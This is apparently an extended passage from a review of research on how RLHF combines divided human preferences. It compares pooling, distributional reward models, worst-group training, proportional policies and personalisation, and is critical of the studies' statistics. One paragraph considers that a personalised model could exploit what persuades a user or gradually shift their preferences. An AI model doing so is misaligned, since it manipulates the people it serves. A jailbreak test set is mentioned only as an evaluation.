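The Malaysian study *Hidden Consensus* measured acceptability directly. Chua and colleagues took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and wrote prompts for which a good answer might depend on a person's culture, religion or region. They used three language models to write three responses to each prompt. For each of the 107 prompts, three of the 20 participants judged the responses and gave a short reason for every verdict.

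A response had majority acceptance if at least two of the three raters accepted it. At least two responses had majority acceptance on 85 prompts (79 per cent), exactly one did on 21 prompts, and none did on one prompt. A rater rejected all three responses to a prompt in only 6 of 321 cases.

These results suggest that good answers are discarded more than that models produce answers everyone rejects. Asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, a model could reasonably say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A method that trains towards a single winner keeps one of these answers and treats the other as worse. The winner is usually acceptable, though. If the winner is the response with the most acceptances on each prompt, raters accepted it in 286 of 321 cases (89 per cent), compared with 65 per cent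 for all responses. All three raters could have rejected the winner on at most one prompt.

However, picking the response with the most acceptances requires information that ordinary comparisons do not record. Under that rule, a response that nobody accepts can win only if nobody accepts any of the others. The study therefore suggests that acceptable answers usually exist, but not that the Borda rule or majority labels would select them. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model or a policy.

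The 79 per cent figure is also weak evidence that participants agreed with one another. If each of them had accepted each response at random 65 per cent of the time, two or more responses would have had majority acceptance on about 80 per cent of prompts. With only three raters per prompt, the counts alone cannot distinguish shared views from a general willingness to accept responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they meant what they marked.

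### Models trained on divided raters

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, trained a reward model on simulated raters. They programmed 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical or formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Within each group, choices were 80 to 85 per cent consistent. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A single reward model fitted to the pooled data agreed with the three groups 41, 56 and 40 per cent of the time.

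The researchers call the best-served group the majority and conclude that pooling let it dominate the other two. But they had made the groups equal in size, so no group was a majority. The results also look more like a failure to learn than the effect of averaging. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement, and the pooled model's overall figure was 47. If it had picked the response that at least two groups preferred in each pair, it would have matched about 60 per cent of choices or more. The data did contain preferences that a model could learn, since separate reward models for different clusters of raters reached 68 per cent overall. The test set was also small. If it was evenly divided, each group had about 80 comparisons, so chance could move its figure by 11 points in either direction.

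Gopinadh and colleagues did not train a policy, and a reward model's agreement with raters on pairs of responses cannot show whether its top-scoring response is acceptable. In the poem example, the fitted reward model ranks the vague mixture first, the critique and the encouragement joint second, and the padded mixture last. Counting the tie as half, it agrees with each rater on 3.5 of the six pairs, or 58 per cent. A reward model that copied the preferences of the raters who want a critique would agree with them on all six pairs and with the others on only one, which also averages 58 per cent. However, its top-scoring response would satisfy half the raters, while the pooled model's satisfies none.

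In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses. They then trained seven language models with DPO, combining the toxicity ratings in five ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time.

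| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since there were about 5,500 separate toxicity ratings but only 1,761 responses to label. Requiring full agreement left even less data, because raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of responses.

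A likely reason averaging did almost as well as keeping every rater's label is that an average still reflects how many raters objected and how strongly, while a majority label does not. The amount of data cannot explain the result, because averaging leaves one label per response, just as majority voting does. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against majority voting than against averaging.

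How the ratings were combined also affected toxicity more than who supplied them. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by a further 0.035, while the gap between keeping all ratings and taking the majority was 0.084. However, a low toxicity score does not mean that participants would find an answer acceptable. A model could reduce toxicity by giving evasive answers that every participant disliked, and the participants never judged the trained models' answers.

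### When models all give similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar language models' answers are. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses to each request from each model. They then converted the responses into embeddings and scored their similarity, with 1 being a perfect match. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

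Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format. When they compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. Neither team collected human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know whether those would be as similar.

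The metaphor example was also a favourable one, because time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. In their own sample of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river, but there were also many less common comparisons, including to a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier.

Even strong repetition would not show that training had averaged people's preferences. The river metaphor is the most common answer, not a compromise between a sculptor and a glacier, so a model that mostly produces it has kept one cluster of answers and dropped the rest. Repetition also does not make any single answer unacceptable, since every rater might approve of the river metaphor and object only after reading it many times.

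Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human judgements on each of 750 responses and 500 pairs of responses. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed about the responses, and also when the responses were similar in quality. This is consistent with the concern that a single score represents divided raters badly, but we should expect a somewhat weaker match anyway, because an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings vary more. When responses are similar in quality, there is also little difference for any score to detect.

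Models can also resemble one another without resembling the average person. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between responses to everyday prompts. The options for each prompt included two that expressed opposite values and one that balanced them. The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression.

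The participants' average scores clustered around the balanced position. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell on the secular side of one scale and the self-expressive side of the other. Only 41 per cent of participants scored within the models' range or further in the same direction.

If these models had averaged the preferences of people like the participants, their answers should have been near the middle. Their lean more likely comes from unrepresentative raters, the developers' policies or their training text. The lean is evidence of one-sidedness, the more familiar failure, rather than of a compromise that pleases nobody.

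A developer also learns less from raters when the answers they compare are similar. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses to a prompt in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets included one that expressed traditional values, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised security. No rule for combining raters' choices can select an answer the raters were not shown.

### Other causes of bland text

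Pooling conflicting preferences is one possible cause of bland text, but raters may also share a taste for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and relate it to findings in psychology that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α × ln π₀(y | x)

where q is the response's true quality, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and α measures the taste for familiar text. Putting this reward into the policy formula gives

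π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × q(x, y))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". (The researchers write β for the weight of the penalty on drift, so their exponent is 1 + α/β.) If α is positive, the exponent is above one, and training widens the gap between common and uncommon responses even if they are equally good. Suppose the starting model tells one of two equally good jokes 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. With α at 0.5 and β at 5, the exponent is 3.5, and the trained model tells them in a proportion of about 80 to 20.

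To test for the bias, the researchers selected 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Raters tended to find the more predictable response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model the researchers used to measure predictability. These values cannot be used directly in the formula above, because the researchers measured predictability per token, not for whole responses. Some of the effect may also reflect quality, since predictable text can be clearer as well as more familiar.

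This cause of blandness does not require raters to disagree. If every rater prefers the familiar joke, they all endorse it, and giving each rater a separate reward model would not make the jokes more original. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking a model for several responses with their probabilities made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, so the trained models could still produce much of the variety.

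Models can also lose variety before they learn from any preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data, through each stage of post-training. They measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. In the version that reasons before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62 per cent of the original model's variety and DPO another 4 per cent. In the version that answers directly, fine-tuning removed a net 38 per cent and DPO another 23 per cent.

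The reasoning version learned from example answers written by only two other models, which probably explains its larger early loss. Even the DPO loss may not come from disagreement between people, because a GPT model judged some of the pairs in the second version's preference data.

Some of this variety was not worth keeping because it came from wrong answers. On MBPP, a programming test, 38 per cent of the lost variety was among correct answers, compared with 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions. In creative writing, both versions lost about 63 per cent of the original variety, but a model acting as judge rated their stories above the original model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Readers may therefore get stories that are individually better but more alike.

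Studies differ on the stage of training at which variety disappears. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can also produce more varied text than the data they should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset.

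Researchers can sometimes trace a repeated pattern in a model's writing to particular training texts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno connected one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A pattern like this can be explained without reference to how raters' judgements were combined.

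Written guidelines can also make answers cautious. If a developer tells raters to prefer neutral answers to political questions, raters who comply will choose them even when they would rather read something else. The comparisons then reflect the developer's rule, though the result may look just like a compromise between raters. Researchers could isolate the effect of pooling by changing only whether the raters want the same thing, while keeping the prompts, responses, guidelines and training method the same.

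### Compromises that divided people accept

Some evidence suggests that people who disagree can like a compromise written by a model. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write group statements on social and political questions from participants' written opinions, then revise them in response to participants' criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together during the process.

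The system predicted how each participant would rank several candidate statements and combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule. Combining preferences by vote can therefore produce text that people on both sides like. But this system used far more information than ordinary RLHF does, because its input included each person's views on the question. A participant could also prefer a statement to a human mediator's without accepting it. And discussion may change what people will accept, but chatbot users normally see an answer without any discussion beforehand.

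Participants' scores in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues clustered around the balanced position, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they preferred balanced responses. Each score was an average over several prompts, so someone who always chose the balanced response would get the same score as someone who chose a traditional response half the time and a secular one the other half.

Participants who chose at random would also tend to score near the middle, with some spread. Each participant saw 20 prompts, of which about seven would concern each scale if the two scales were equally common. Someone picking at random among the three positions would then score more than 0.15 from the midpoint about a third of the time, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the variation between participants may therefore be chance, and their clustering in the middle is not firm evidence that they wanted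 a compromise.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

If most disagreement comes from careless or unstable answers, pooling is the right response, and the failures in the earlier examples should be rare. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how stable raters' answers are in two datasets where people scored content from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored the same or nearly the same exchange. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20 per cent.

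One person rated a model's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call such ratings non-attitudes, meaning the rater has no real opinion to report. They put 25 of the 44 pairs of inconsistent ratings for identical content in this category. Another 14 seemed to reflect opinions that raters formed on the spot, as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The same person could reasonably find that answer balanced one day and evasive another.

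In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers compared each person's ratings of differently worded prompts with the same meaning. In 71 per cent of 281 cases the two ratings were within 15 points, but in 17 per cent they were more than 30 points apart. One participant gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

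Disagreement between raters is therefore a poor measure of how much their values differ. Ali and colleagues counted a one-point difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, and by that measure raters disagreed on 85 per cent of responses. Many people would probably change their own ratings by that much if asked again. Agreement on toxicity was also low within demographic groups. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 among women, men, liberals, conservatives, and Black and White participants, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sorting raters by such categories would leave most of the disagreement in place, whether or not it is noise.

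But these results do not show that disagreement is merely noise. Most ratings in both datasets were fairly stable, and many of the unstable ones in PRISM concerned greetings, which people have little reason to have opinions about. Ghafouri and colleagues argue only that developers should check that raters have genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them.

Raters' errors may also fail to cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. If carelessness explains the gap, pooling the ratings would make a model more permissive than careful raters want. But a consistency test also tends to select harsh raters, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. When the researchers removed the inconsistent raters, they may therefore have lost some people with stable but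 more lenient views.

Instability in raters' answers also affects measurements of acceptability. Chua and colleagues recorded each judgement once, and they asked about value-laden topics, where Ghafouri and colleagues expect answers to be least stable. A response that three people reject today might be acceptable to one of them next week. Researchers would need to ask more people, and ask at least some of them twice, before concluding that no rater accepts an output.

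## Training methods that keep disagreement

Researchers have proposed several training methods that treat disagreement between raters as information about what people want. The poem example, in which half the raters accept only the frank critique (A) and the other half accept only the encouragement (B), can be used to compare them. Suppose again that a rater's favourite is worth 1 to them, the vague mixture (C) 0.3, the padded mixture (D) 0.2 and the other group's favourite 0. Standard RLHF with β at 5 produces C 87 per cent of the time, although no rater accepts it.

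### Reward models that predict a spread of opinion

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores with a probability for each. It can therefore distinguish a response that divides raters from one that everybody finds mediocre. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. One gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. When a rater prefers y to z, the loss is

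loss = −ln Φ([μ(y) − μ(z)] / √[σ(y)² + σ(z)²])

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. The expression after the logarithm is the chance that a score drawn from y's distribution beats one drawn from z's. The other version, called categorical, divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and gives each response a probability for every score. It finds the chance that y beats z by going through all pairs of scores, counting ties as half.

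Both versions work with ordinary pooled comparisons and need only a few extra outputs from the reward model. More data would not remove the spread, because the spread represents differences in what raters want or how they judge.

To test whether the method could detect such differences, the researchers used a dataset from Anthropic in which people had judged half the pairs of responses on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They did not tell the reward model which criterion applied to which pair. They then calculated

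r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

which is lower when more of the variation comes from something other than the response. In the version with means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both detected the mixture, but a value of 0.53 meant two criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other. A developer would need a dataset known to use one criterion in order to interpret the number.

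The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe response and one harmful one. They ranked the responses by mean score and also by a low quantile, the score that a response has only a 1 per cent chance of falling below.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
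|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, low quantile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the low quantile. Without it, both distributional models ranked the harmful response first more often than the standard model did. A harmful response tends to score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so a low quantile gives it a low overall score almost regardless of how helpful it is.

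In the poem example, the same caution favours the compromise. A ties with both C and D although C always beats D, so A can never score between them. A categorical model that fits the win rates exactly must therefore give A a 50% chance of scoring above C and a 50% chance of scoring below D, and the same is true of B. Ranking by the low quantile puts C first and D second, so even D, the padded mixture, beats A and B, the two answers that raters want. The result would be the same if C were worth 0.6.

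The spread is more useful as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers inspect responses with a large spread, which in the poem example would be A and B. But the model draws the two scores independently, so it doesn't record that the raters who like A are the ones who dislike B.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose fitting a reward model to each group of raters and then training one policy for whichever group fares worst:

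π* = the policy π that maximises [the lowest group's average reward under π] − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The developer needs to know which choices came from the same rater, but not which group the rater belongs to. The expectation-maximisation algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits each model to its assigned raters' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During policy training, each update finds the group with the lowest average reward and moves the policy towards that group's preferences.

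In the poem example, the result depends on whether the policy can randomise. If it must always give the same response, the method chooses C, which gives both groups 0.3. D gives both groups 0.2, and A and B each leave one group with 0. If the policy can randomise, writing A and B half the time each gives both groups an average of 0.5, and adding any C would lower it. With β at 5 and all four responses equally likely at the start, the penalty for drift leaves A and B at about 39 per cent each, C at 14 and D at 9. Each rater then accepts 39 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent after standard RLHF.

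This calculation uses the true values, which the method has to estimate from comparisons. If raters never make mistakes, and the fit includes a small penalty on squared scores, then for the group that wants a critique, A and B score equally far from zero on opposite sides, as do C and D at a smaller distance. An even mix of A and B therefore averages 0, while C scores more than 0 for both groups. The method would choose C even though it had identified the groups perfectly. It can recover the true values only if raters make the kind of mistakes the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so that their error rates show how strongly they feel.

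Which group counts as worst off also depends on where each group's scale starts. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores could make the other group always the worst off. Comparisons cannot show where the scales start, so developers have to decide how to line them up.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the task of continuing film reviews. In the training data, 80 per cent of the preferences favoured positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Standard RLHF produced long positive reviews, while the new method produced short positive ones. A short positive review could satisfy both groups, so the experiment tested whether the method neglects a minority but not how it handles incompatible wishes.

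They then trained Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on preferences from GPT-4, which played raters from two groups. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted all the raters into the correct groups. GPT-4 also compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. In one of three tests, using a single reward model trained on ten times as many raters from one group as from the other produced win rates of 56 per cent for the larger group and 45 per cent for the smaller. The new method produced 58 and 56 per cent. But a single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group produced 56 and 53 per cent, so balancing the data accounted for most of the smaller group's gain. The researchers used only 50 prompts, so chance could move a win rate by about 14 points in either direction.

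### Answers in proportion to their support

Another approach is to produce each response with a probability equal to the share of raters who favour it. The strictest version, random dictatorship, picks a rater at random and outputs that rater's favourite response. In the poem example, it produces A and B equally often, so each rater gets an unacceptable answer half the time.

Random dictatorship uses only raters' first choices. If C were worth 0.6 to every rater, it would still produce A and B equally often, giving each rater an average of 0.5. It can never choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite, however good the compromise is, which is the opposite mistake to the Borda rule's. Proportionality also gives raters fewer acceptable answers on average when one group is larger. If 80 per cent of raters accept only one answer and 20 per cent accept only another, a policy that follows the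 majority gives the average rater an acceptable answer 80 per cent of the time. A proportional policy does so 68 per cent of the time, although it doesn't exclude anyone.

Pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to carry out random dictatorship. Suppose half the raters rank C first and D second, while the other half prefer both A and B to C, and C to D. If each half splits evenly between A and B, the pairwise results are the same as in the poem example. Random dictatorship should produce C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, but a method that uses only the pooled results must treat the two populations the same.

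Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use what the comparisons do show. Let m(y) be the share of raters who prefer y to its strongest rival. Anyone whose favourite is y must be among them, so m(y) is an upper limit on the share of raters who like y best. The policy is

π(y) = m(y) / (sum of m over all responses)

In the poem example, m is one half for A, B and C. It is 0 for D because everyone prefers C to D. The policy therefore writes each of A, B and C a third of the time. Each rater accepts one answer in three, which is better than under standard RLHF but worse than under random dictatorship. C gets a third of the output because, on these data, it might be the favourite of half the raters.

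Kim and colleagues prove that the policy respects unanimity and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. For example, a group with 20 per cent of the raters cannot push its favourite above 60 per cent of the output. The rule doesn't need rater identities. It also has a setting that moves the policy from proportionality towards the response with the highest m, but this would make no difference here because A, B and C are tied.

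They measure proportionality by dividing each response's share of the output by the share of raters who like it best, then taking the lowest ratio. A score of 1 is perfect. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, their rule scored 0.49, and people preferred its choices to films picked at random 60 per cent of the time. Standard RLHF and Nash learning won 78 and 77 per cent of such comparisons but scored 0, because each left out at least one film that was somebody's favourite.

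The results were weaker for language models. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on simulated raters' rankings of ten colours. The proportional rule scored 0.09 and DPO scored 0, but the rule had a win rate of 62 per cent against the original model, compared with 86 per cent for DPO. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 supplying the preferences, the rule scored 0.14 and DPO 0.13 when raters differed over the level of expertise. When raters differed over style, the rule scored 0.50 and DPO 0.38. The method needs about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

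### Learning who wants what

Every policy described so far gives everyone the same mix of answers. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a 51–49 split to argue that no such policy is good enough. Following the majority leaves 49 per cent of people always unhappy, while answering in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They propose that the model choose its answer after learning who is asking. In the poem example, each rater would then always get an acceptable answer, provided the model identified their group correctly.

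A separate reward model for each person would need far more comparisons than most people will supply. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number needed by having all raters share k learned features. Each rater's reward is a sum of these features with personal weights, as in linear social choice. With 4,096 features from a language model and 1,000 raters, for example, giving each rater a weight for every feature takes about 4.1 million weights. Compressing the features linearly to 32 shared ones takes about 131,000 parameters, plus 32,000 for the raters' weights. Each person still has to supply some comparisons. Park and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the shortfall of a personalised policy shrinks no faster than the square root of k/n, where n is the number of comparisons per person. Halving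 the shortfall therefore takes at least four times as many comparisons from each person.

They also describe a cheaper version that sorts raters into K clusters and trains a policy for each. The fit maximises

sum over raters i of [the highest, over clusters k, of the log-likelihood of rater i's choices under reward model k]

so each rater counts towards the reward model that predicts them best. With more clusters, people in the same cluster have more similar preferences, but each reward model has fewer comparisons to learn from.

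Barreto and colleagues tested shared features on synthetic users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The reward model had to learn useful features from the users' choices. After ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted that user's other preferences about 70 per cent of the time. It adapted well with 30 comparisons, and further comparisons helped only slightly. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten examples in their prompts, though current models might do better.

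Personalising an ordinary reward model afterwards didn't work. When the researchers trained the features without rater identities and then fitted only the last layer to each new user, accuracy was about the same as with no personalisation. Developers therefore need an anonymous identifier for each rater in the original data, which Barreto and colleagues regard as a small requirement. Their analysis also suggests that recruiting many raters is better than collecting more comparisons from a few, because extra comparisons from the same people provide little information about how others differ.

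*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier method that infers each user's position in a shared space of preferences. Its reported accuracy for known raters on a public dataset was 61.49 per cent. Barreto and colleagues' method reached 61.61 per cent when they reproduced that test as closely as they could.

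Developers can also infer what a user wants from the request. *MiCRo* (2025) first fits a mixture of reward models to ordinary comparisons, then trains a router to weight each model according to a description of the user's aims. With 50 annotated examples for each of nine attributes, average accuracy rose from 78 per cent with fixed weights to 82 per cent with the router. Accuracy rose for six attributes and fell for three, in one case from 90 to 81 per cent. A user who asked for honest comments on a poem could get the critique without having supplied any comparisons, but the router would have little basis for setting the weights if the user said nothing about their aims.

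Evidence from people's own choices is less encouraging. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) sorted 21 of the people who had compared summaries for OpenAI into two clusters. A single reward model correctly predicted 52.1 per cent of choices, and the clusters' own models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent. All three were close to chance, although raters in that project had usually agreed with one another. The reward models had apparently learned little of what the raters shared, so the experiment is a weak test of whether clustering works. Separate models helped much more in Gopinadh and colleagues' simulation, but its 60 raters were programmed to belong to groups with clear and stable preferences.

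An accurate reward model for each person may not be enough either. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots for scripted users who preferred different speeds, heights or levels of energy use. Some users' reward models were much harder to train against than others, which left those users poorly served. The researchers instead started training for one user from a policy already trained for another. Average satisfaction was then 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative method. Kim and Choi did not test language models.

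How accurately a model must identify a user's group depends on how good the compromise is. In the poem example, a model that identifies the group correctly with probability q gives the user an average value of q. That beats C whenever q is above 0.3, so even choosing between the two groups by coin toss is better than the compromise. If C were worth 0.6, the model would need to be right more than 60 per cent of the time. Suppose that users choose as their group would in 80 per cent of comparisons between a critique and encouragement. The majority of three such choices then indicates the correct group about 90 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 94 per cent. But somebody who wants frank comments on a poem might want encouragement about a job application, so an assignment that is correct for one prompt can be wrong for the next.

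### Asking the user

A system can be designed to show the user a clarifying question when their preference is unclear. Gârbacea recommends this design, without an experiment to test it, for cases where the system cannot determine whether a user wants a detailed or a concise answer. In the poem example, a single question ("Would you like frank criticism or encouragement?") would let every rater get an acceptable answer. If the model already assigns 80 per cent probability to one preference, the question is worthwhile only if the interruption reduces the value to the user by less than 0.2 on the same scale. Clarifying questions also avoid relying on raters to represent users, who may want different things.

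Offering several answers saves the extra turn, but only if the user can choose between them. The raters have not judged a response that gives a critique and then encouragement. People who accept only encouragement might reject anything that includes the critique, so the combined response could be another compromise that nobody accepts. Showing two short previews and letting the user pick one to read in full would avoid this.

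### Tests with real raters

Siththaranjan et al. and Shashidhar et al. fitted reward models built on language models to people's choices, but neither trained a language model to write answers. Chakraborty et al. and Kim et al. did train language models, but they replaced human raters with classifiers, fixed rules, simulated rankings and GPT models. Barreto et al. used their reward model to select among existing responses, and judged the selections by the preferences of synthetic users. In another test, they treated publicly available reward models as raters. None of these experiments involved asking people whether they accepted the answers of a model trained on their preferences.

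### When one answer affects everyone

Gârbacea argues in a 2026 position paper that developers should replace aggregated preferences with personalised ones. In this view, a model trained for an average user suits nobody particularly well, while personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making the majority worse off. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks, and systems that can serve thousands of individually adapted models from one graphics processor.

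Critics object that personalisation removes shared standards. If a model behaves differently for each user, auditors and regulators cannot easily establish how it behaves. Some answers, such as instructions for something dangerous or false claims that the user passes on, also affect other people. Gârbacea accepts this and proposes "bounded personalization". Developers would freely personalise style, tone, length and level of expertise, but would personalise answers on value-laden or sensitive topics only with safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others would be the same for everyone.

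This seems right for the poem, because the kind of feedback one user gets doesn't affect anyone else. It helps less with the earlier disagreement over how to taper off a prescribed drug. If that counts as safety-critical information, the developer still needs one rule, and the raters who want a full answer still disagree with those who want a refusal. Raters may also disagree about which topics belong in the universal category. Gârbacea suggests settling its boundaries through transparent deliberation that people can contest. Personalisation therefore leaves developers fewer questions on which to combine preferences, but those may be among the hardest.

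Another objection is that a model that learns what a person likes also learns what persuades them. It could exploit that knowledge, gradually shift their preferences or show them only views they already hold. Gârbacea replies that imposing majority preferences on everyone is also a form of manipulation, through homogenisation. This comparison is weak, because a standard answer doesn't exploit an individual's vulnerabilities. Gârbacea's practical proposals are more persuasive. They would let users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and have independent auditors test it for manipulation.

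Sharing a resource creates a further difficulty, because one user's gain can be another's loss. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each user had their own AI agent with a single agent that served them all. They ran 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging software changes, or a group order or booking. The teams generally produced worse results for the group, even when the agents could message one another. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, teams sharing a computing budget achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, while the single agent achieved 64 per cent. In the clinic, teams rescheduled patients in 70 per cent of cases and the single agent in 84 per cent. For group orders and bookings, the single agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams.

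Much of the gap came from poor coordination. In the largest teams sharing a computing budget, many agents never acted at all. In the group orders, agents nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before the order was placed in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Better procedures often helped. Explicit instructions raised the clinic teams' success rate to 95 per cent, higher than a single agent achieved without them. In some of the other scenarios, having a team lead set priorities closed the gap.

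The results show that giving each user a separate agent doesn't settle how to divide something the users share. They are not evidence that personalised reward models make groups worse off, because the agents in this study were general-purpose models that each received one user's request, not models trained on individual preferences. The single agent also had to weigh conflicting wishes, but it had information about who wanted what and why, which a reward model trained on pooled comparisons lacks.
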